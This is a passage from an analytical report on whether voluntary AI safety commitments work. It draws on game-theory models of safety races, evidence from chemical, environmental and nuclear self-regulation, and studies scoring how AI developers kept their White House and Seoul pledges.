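If five other developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of an accident that would bring in a strict law, the chance that none of them has one is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. So even if a sixth company's restraint would otherwise be certain to prevent the law, it will succeed only 59 percent of the time. The most the company should be willing to spend on restraint for this purpose falls from 100 to 59, and its highest acceptable safety level falls from 10 to 7.7. Both fall further with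 more rivals or more careless ones.

Companies also differ in how much they have to lose. In Nentjes and de Vries's *On Coordination of Abatement in Voluntary Agreements* (2011), each firm promises to cut pollution in return for cuts by the others. The firms that can cut most cheaply, and those that regulation would hurt most, make the largest cuts. Without a credible threat of regulation, the firms reach no agreement. A small AI developer below the compute threshold of any likely law would have little reason to join such a bargain, whatever it thought about safety.

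### Two rivals and a costly safeguard

Competition can undermine a promise even if everyone agrees that the safeguard is worth having. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have promised to test each new model for two months before release. Either can quietly drop the testing and get to market sooner. The table shows what each earns, with company A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
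|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept their word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

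A penalty for dropping the safeguard changes the result if it is larger than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that drops the safeguard alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would earn if both kept it. If both drop it, each earns 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would earn by keeping the safeguard alone. Each company now does better by keeping the safeguard, whatever the other does. Losing a government contract would work as well as a fine. If only one breach in four is detected, though, the penalty has to be larger than 4.

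A company might instead promise to test for two months as long as its rival does. Some developers have written conditions of this kind into their safety frameworks. Such a condition can work if the companies release model after model, but it achieves nothing if they meet only once and choose at the same time. A company that cheats earns 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but its rival then stops testing too, and both earn 2 from then on. Cheating therefore gains the company 1 once and loses it 1 in every later round, which leaves it worse off overall if it values the next round at more than half as much as the current one.

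This calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If each company values every round at 80 percent of the one before, keeping the promise is still slightly better than cheating when the rival notices after three rounds, but worse when the rival notices after four. If the rival never notices, the condition does nothing to deter cheating. A conditional promise about something visible, such as watermarks or the publication of a safety framework, is therefore much stronger than one about how hard a company tests its models internally.

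A conditional promise can also break down by mistake. If company A wrongly believes that company B has cut its testing, A cuts its own. B sees this and does the same, so two companies that were both keeping their word end up with no safeguard. Reliable information about rivals guards against false suspicion as well as cheating.

### Safety commitments in an AI race

The payoffs in the two-firm game are assumptions. If skipping tests often led to disasters that ruined the company, no sensible company would skip them, and there would be no dilemma. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let the payoffs vary with the risk.

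In the model, two developers race through about 100 rounds of development towards a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions, while an unsafe one doesn't and moves faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Because the prize is much larger than the other sums, the outcome depends almost entirely on speed and the chance of disaster.

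Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast and keep it only if there is no disaster. The pair does better by being unsafe if 1.5 times the chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1, which means the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. A single developer is more tempted to be unsafe, because it can then win the whole prize against a safe rival. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it will choose safety only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the two would be better off if both were safe, but each has an incentive to be unsafe. According to Han and colleagues, only this range needs any governance.

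That conclusion accounts only for the developers in the race. In the model, the unsafe developer loses its own winnings in a disaster, with no harm to the public. That is the only reason a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as acceptable. If a released AI model could help someone start a pandemic, society would want precautions at a far lower level of risk, and companies and society would want different things over a much wider range of risks.

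Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race, but the commitment took effect only if both agreed. Developers who refused could take risks without punishment. If a developer committed and then cheated, its partner or an outside institution could slow its development. The simulation followed 100 developers, who tended to copy the strategies that earned the most.

At low risk, developers who openly refused to commit came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle zone, the developers who prevailed made commitments, kept their word with partners who had also committed, and punished cheats. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without any commitment. Punishing all unsafe conduct, with no option to commit, did worse. When punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even where developers gained from taking risks. When it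 slowed the punisher as much as the unsafe developer, a lot of unsafe conduct survived in the middle zone.

The result is encouraging for voluntary commitments only if developers know who has committed, find out when a partner cheats, and can punish the cheat. When punishment was inefficient, some developers did well by committing and then cheating. Nobody in the model has to make a commitment, but those who do are bound by it. The White House and Seoul pledges are also voluntary, but they don't bind the companies that make them. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as the punishment, and that companies could use legal contracts to hold each other to safety agreements.

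Those who use the successful strategy act safely only with partners who have committed. This is why refusing to commit gives no advantage in the middle zone. But in a real industry with a few determined holdouts, the same strategy would lead the companies most willing to be careful to stop being careful.

### Customers, staff and courts

Companies have reasons to keep their promises regardless of new laws or what their rivals do. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) notes that a good environmental reputation can raise demand for a firm's products, and that companies in an agreement may save money by sharing information and innovations. A bank choosing an AI supplier may well prefer one that has promised to test its models and protect its systems.

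Whether this reward lasts depends on repeat business. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose customers may buy once or many times. The firm may offer low quality to save money if it sells to them only once, but may keep quality high to build a reputation if it expects to sell to them again. AI companies mostly sell subscriptions and long contracts, so they are closer to the repeat-sale case.

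Staff also put pressure on companies to keep their promises. Experienced AI researchers can find another job quickly, and some care a great deal about safety. They can see things that customers cannot, such as a test that managers cut short. A company that breaks its promises may lose people it needs, and those people may tell others what they saw.

A company may keep its promise to protect itself from liability. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, a company that ran the tests it had promised will find it easier to argue that it took reasonable care, while one that skipped them may see its written promise used as evidence against it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit is less effective at deterring a catastrophe than at deterring an ordinary accident.

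Regulators may also be more lenient with companies that volunteer. Innes and Sam (2008) describe an American environmental programme that offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Signatories to the EU's code of practice get comparable benefits.

Some companies may welcome a law. Lyon and Maxwell mention that firms sometimes take voluntary steps to raise their rivals' costs or to influence future rules. A developer that already pays for a large safety team would gain if the law made its competitors pay for one too. That gives it a reason to keep its own promise and show that the safeguard is practical.

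These motives are strongest when the people harmed are also the company's customers. A customer will leave a supplier that leaks its data, but has much less reason to leave one whose model gives a stranger advice on growing a pathogen, as long as the product works well. Reputation therefore protects customers better than it protects other people, who bear most of the severe risks in the Seoul commitments.

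A more general objection is that all these audiences reward the appearance of safety, because they cannot watch the tests. Suppose that publishing a framework costs a company 1, carrying it out costs another 9, and a reputation for safety is worth 12. A company that does both gains 2, while one that publishes the framework and ignores it gains 11, as long as nobody finds out.

Disclosure and audits make faking less profitable. Auditors do not need to catch every broken promise, provided that a company loses enough money when it is caught. If exposure wipes out the whole reputational gain, an audit with a 75 percent chance of catching the faker makes honesty at least as profitable as faking. If exposure also drives away existing customers worth another 12, a 37.5 percent chance is enough.

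However, the auditor has to examine the testing itself. An auditor who only confirms that the framework exists and that someone is in charge of it would pass a company that is faking compliance. The findings also have to reach people who can act on them. Under the White House accord, directors receive the auditor's report. If they keep a bad report to themselves, customers and staff will go on rewarding the company as if it had kept its word.

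## What did voluntary programmes achieve in other industries?

American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they have promised to cut them. Economists can therefore compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that did not. The results are mixed, but the best-studied programme without real penalties did not make its members cut pollution any faster.

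### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emission targets. One code called for continuing cuts in waste and releases, which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

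King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but they found no evidence that it made them better.

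Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen large cuts and might well have credited Responsible Care. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017, but that could be due to the programme or to laws and equipment that affected non-members just as much.

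King and Lenox's comparison is weakened by the fact that companies chose whether to join. If the companies that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution, the programme would look less effective than it was. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used conditions at a company's other plants, which made the company more likely to join without affecting the plant being studied. For example, if officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up a plant there, membership becomes less of a burden for the whole company, but nothing changes at its plant in Louisiana.

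The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-member plants. An earlier draft found no average effect in most tests and smaller increases in some, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The programme seems to have done more for the industry's reputation. When one chemical company has an accident, others suffer too. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up the programme. Members apparently got some of the protection they wanted without cutting pollution faster than their competitors.

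Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66. The programme may have worked better on accidents because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on its neighbours.

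### What outside certification added

Critics blamed the programme's weaknesses partly on the lack of outside checks. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. But when the campaigners tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005 members had to have independent auditors certify their management practices every three years.

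Two studies compared members with non-members before and after this change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

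One likely reason is that the auditors certified how a company managed its risks, not whether its emissions had fallen. There may also have been little room left to reduce accidents. Li and colleagues (2014) found that members were no longer safer than non-members from 1995 to 2010, so either the early benefit had faded or the rest of the industry had caught up.

Certification has a better record elsewhere. Li and colleagues review several studies that found better environmental performance at facilities certified under ISO 9000 and ISO 14001, international standards for quality and environmental management. Auditors for these standards also examine management systems, so the scope of the audit can only be part of the explanation.

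### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Innes and Sam note that the agency called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that a company that refused would face no special scrutiny. Releases fell, but economists have disagreed ever since about how much of the fall the programme caused.

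Several other factors could explain the reductions. The baseline year was three years before the launch, so cuts that companies had already made counted towards the targets. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing them out. Companies also expected new federal limits on hazardous air pollutants, including some of the 17 chemicals. And a company could reduce its releases without producing less waste, by sending more of it to recyclers.

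Khanna and Damon (1999) concluded that participants in the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program cut their releases by more than non-participants, but by less than the programme's goals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined individual facilities from 1991 to 1995 and found little evidence that participation made a difference. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster between 1988 and 1995.

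Bi and Khanna attribute part of the disagreement to how researchers count participants. Suppose a company has ten plants of equal size. Four take part and cut releases by 30 percent, while the other six cut them by 10 percent, as non-participants do. The true effect is 20 percentage points, but a researcher who counts all ten plants as participants will see an average cut of 18 percent and conclude that the effect is only 8 points.

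But Vidovic and Khanna also had data on which facilities took part, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The programme probably sped up cuts at some plants, but nobody has established by how much. Researchers can at least debate the amount, because the EPA specified the chemicals, the baseline and the dates.

### Who follows through on self-policing

The EPA also reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Some facilities that do this promise to keep policing themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied which of them fulfilled this promise, using records from 1993 to 2003 of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

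Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports that facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

This fits Glachant's point that a company under threat may sign a promise it does not intend to keep. Inspections continue after the company signs, which makes the promise harder to drop quietly. But inspections matter partly because inspectors can report violations that lead to fines. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

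A company's record also helps regulators decide whom to trust. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that voluntary disclosure of violations reliably predicted better compliance, but only among facilities that already had clean records. A regulator could reasonably inspect those facilities less often after they disclose a violation, but it would be a mistake to do the same for a habitual offender because it had disclosed once.

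### The nuclear industry's stricter version

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over its members. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months, against standards above the legal minimum.

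A poor INPO evaluation is unpleasant for the people in charge. Chief executives receive the results personally, according to World Nuclear News's *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They also see a ranking of the best and worst performers at a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new management or a shutdown, according to a presentation that CSIS published.

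INPO is also backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which independently licenses and inspects plants and can fine their operators. NRC inspectors read INPO's reports but are not allowed to base regulatory action on them. However, King and Lenox note that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Insurance adds a financial incentive. Insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires operators to share the cost of a serious accident at any American plant, so each utility has a good financial reason to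 support tough evaluations of other utilities' reactors.

It is hard to measure how much INPO itself achieved, because every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Camacho mentions MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The lack of another major accident is weak evidence because such accidents are rare.

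INPO keeps its reports secret, which probably makes operators more candid but may leave the public unaware of safety problems. GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

The arrangement is now under some strain. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026, according to Camacho. The NRC also plans fewer inspections at existing plants, which its chair has defended by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO is effective partly because of the regulator, reducing inspections may weaken the self-regulation the NRC intends to rely on.

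### The conditions that recur

| | Numerical target | Outside check | Pressure on those who fall short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None for emissions | None at first; industry peers from 1996 | Expulsion, on paper | No cut in pollution from membership; fewer accidents in the early years |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | None for emissions | Independent auditors | Members must obtain a certificate | No detectable effect of certification |
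| 33/50 | 33 percent, then 50 percent | Emissions reports required by law | None specific to the programme | Disputed |
| INPO | Graded evaluations of each plant | Visits by INPO staff and experts from other operators | Pressure on boards, insurance costs and a regulator in reserve | Good record, but no comparison group |

King and Lenox suggest that penalties may need to come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or independent certifiers. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the more successful programmes have clear, impartial evaluations and a forum for changing the rules.

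The table suggests that an outside check achieves little if a bad result has few consequences. Expulsion is a serious penalty only if membership is valuable, as it is for a nuclear operator that needs insurance. Competition law can also stop companies from punishing each other, which is another reason to leave penalties to a regulator. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman intended it to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). These programmes differ in many ways at once, so we cannot tell from them how much each condition contributes.

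### Where the comparison with AI is weak

There are too few leading AI developers for a study like King and Lenox's. Only six companies signed the White House accord of 2026, and a researcher who compared them with a handful of others could not separate the effect of signing from other differences between the companies. Small numbers make cooperation easier, which helped INPO. But regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so an operator lost little by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a method for making models more reliable may be a commercial secret.

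AI also changes much faster. Responsible Care took 16 years to require independent auditors, and some members challenged INPO's authority for its first five years. A good valve maintenance procedure can remain useful for decades, whereas a safety test for AI models may be obsolete within a year. AI developers also have short compliance records, so a regulator has little basis for deciding whose promises to trust.

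Nobody has agreed on what to measure either. King and Lenox could count pounds of each chemical because the law required plants to report them, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A regulator could count AI incidents, but a developer that monitors its models carefully will find more of them than one that doesn't. The most severe harms may not have happened yet, so a company could have a count of zero because it was careful or because it was lucky.

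Both Responsible Care and INPO began after a disaster, and their members then had years to improve them. That approach is much less acceptable if the first disaster could be a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Some mistakes with AI are also impossible to reverse. For example, a developer cannot recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them.

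## Do AI companies keep their commitments?

Researchers have checked the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments in some detail. They had to rely mostly on what the companies publish, so they know much more about what the companies have disclosed than about what the companies have done. Based on this evidence, the largest developers have kept most of their White House promises, while the other signatories have kept fewer than half. Only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published the safety framework they promised by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

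### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledge. They split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own public disclosures up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

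OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent according to the full text, though the abstract Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives 52 percent. The table shows what produced the highest and lowest scores.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Apple | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 53% |
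| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Total | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 53% |

OpenAI lost five points. It lost two on public reports because the researchers did not find an adequate account of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. It lost the other three for lack of evidence of an insider-threat programme, a trust and safety team with enough resources or authority, and work to help citizens understand AI. No company earned that last point.

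Apple earned its four points for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, reporting what its models can do, advancing safety research and advancing privacy. It had only five months between signing and the cut-off, compared with seventeen for the first signatories.

The full text gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 and 23 percent, because it lists Palantir's score as zero in one place and 100 percent in another. The lower average matches the statement that eleven companies scored zero.

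A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, requires companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well without saying how, since a detailed description could help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators on weights, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without giving away its defences.

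Some of the points were easy to get. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking although they made no models that produce sound or images. Without those 32 points, the average falls from 53 to 50 percent. All sixteen companies also got a point for belonging to the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

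Wang and colleagues were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covers its AI systems. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and looked for information sharing beyond it.

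The overall percentage also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and protecting model weights for only three, so the commitments that are easiest to observe count for more. If each commitment counts equally, the average is 49 percent.

### Why the early signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent.

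These two comparisons are nearly the same, because all six Forum members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, about the same as the later signatories. This suggests that the date of signing does not explain the difference in scores, though one company is weak evidence.

The figures also don't show that signing early or joining the Forum made any company more careful. A rich developer that already had a large safety team in 2023 would have found the pledge easy to sign, had good reason to join the Forum, and had plenty to publish. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices were a better match for the promises.

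A year after the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the companies had made progress on testing, watermarking and safety research. Heikkilä found less evidence of information sharing, reports by outsiders and public reporting. The replies were brief and the companies chose what to mention, but the results mostly agree with the later scores.

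### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. Twelve of the twenty signatories had one in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

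Another list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published such a policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM had instead published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The count seems to have changed little since then. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer published a policy on 3 December 2026 covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. At least thirteen developers now have such a document, but DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so twelve of the twenty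 signatories are still known to have one.

Besides publishing a framework, the signatories promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On METR's reading, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the pledge's strongest promise into a public framework by the end of 2025, and some of those six have since weakened that promise.

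### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the same twelve documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They work at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. They took their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that a company should state the greatest risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

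Each framework received between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Anthropic scored 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance, so its overall grade was 34 percent, the highest of the twelve. OpenAI got 33 percent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18.

These grades measure how much of a demanding checklist a company has put in writing, not the share of its promises it has kept. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and point out that AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices. But the high standard only partly explains the low grades, since a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

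Some gaps were common to nearly all the frameworks:

- None of them committed the company to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already thought of.
- All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk is acceptable, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.
- Seven had nothing on internal audit.
- Only Anthropic's described in detail an executive with responsibility for risk.

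Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for wording such as "may consider". A company that says it may consider a pause cannot be shown to have broken its word, so a simple count of broken promises would favour it over a company that names the test result at which it will stop. A record of compliance therefore means little without a measure of how much the company promised.

The study has several limits. It grades companies' documents rather than their conduct, and it gives credit for a threshold even if the company has set it far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent. The grades go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* shows that the policy has since reached version 3.4.

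The choice of evidence can change the ranking as well. Meta and Google DeepMind scored almost the same here, with 21 and 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

### Missing reports and delayed models

It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. In one documented failure, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's tests and limitations. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

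A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of cyberattack skills. The final version, released a month after the model, omitted those thresholds.

Of the six companies based in G7 countries in the Future of Life Institute's sample, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had submitted substantive answers to the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had submitted none. Participation is voluntary, so this measures willingness to be open more than compliance.

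Sometimes a company keeps its promise without removing the risk. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing a model only after the company had used it widely in-house for a period. This didn't break the White House commitments, which covered only testing before public release, but a model can do damage before it is released.

There is also some evidence of restraint. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. According to the same article, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. Such delays are expensive in a fast-moving market, so these companies do not treat their safety promises as mere publicity. It is less clear how far the promises caused the delays, and outsiders cannot count the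 times a company should have paused but did not.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

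The table sets its results beside the two earlier measures. A dash means that the company was outside the study.

| Company | Home country | White House promises, end of 2024 | Framework grade, 2025 | Institute's grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | US | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | US (Google) | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | US | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
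| Z.ai | China | – | No framework | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | – | – | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | US | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | – | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | – | No framework | F (0.33) |

(The institute's own text calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one place.)

The three measures rank the companies in roughly the same order, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent. All three reward companies that publish a lot, and the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI.

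The index also covers much more than promises, including safety benchmark results, military uses of AI and the treatment of whistleblowers. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company that kept all its commitments could still lose credit for disagreeing with that call.

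The institute's views therefore influenced what the reviewers looked at, though not directly what grades they gave. The institute published the evidence, so readers can weigh it differently. Each reviewer was free to decide which indicators mattered most, but readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed because the individual grades are confidential.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a dangerous level. Rewriting a promise before it has to be kept would not count as a breach in any of the scores above.

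### Mistral and the effect of home jurisdiction

Mistral came last in the index although it is based in the EU, which has the most extensive AI law of the three home jurisdictions in the table. It signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice. In November 2026 it also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, in which signatories promise shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Yet the institute found no public framework from Mistral, no answers to the OECD and no reply to its own questionnaire.

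The index is poor evidence that strict rules at home fail to make a company safer. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of advanced models in August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The EU's code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have shown the regulator a document that the public cannot see. The EU's law also applies to any company that offers its models there, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which came top of the index.

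Companies from the same country also differ widely. The five American developers' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread almost twice the gap between the American average of 1.78 and the Chinese average of 0.74. Mistral is the only European company in the sample, so the effect of being European can't be separated from factors specific to Mistral, whose leaders, the institute notes, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

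National law does seem to affect what companies do in the specific areas it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that binding Chinese rules on content labels and incident reports gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. In 2026 the institute attributed the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulations rather than the companies' own choices. Those regulations may have kept the two companies off the bottom of the rankings, but neither ranked near the top.

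### What would the companies have done anyway?

A company can keep a pledge by doing what it would have done anyway. None of these studies measures what the signatories would have done without their pledges, so they can't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once.

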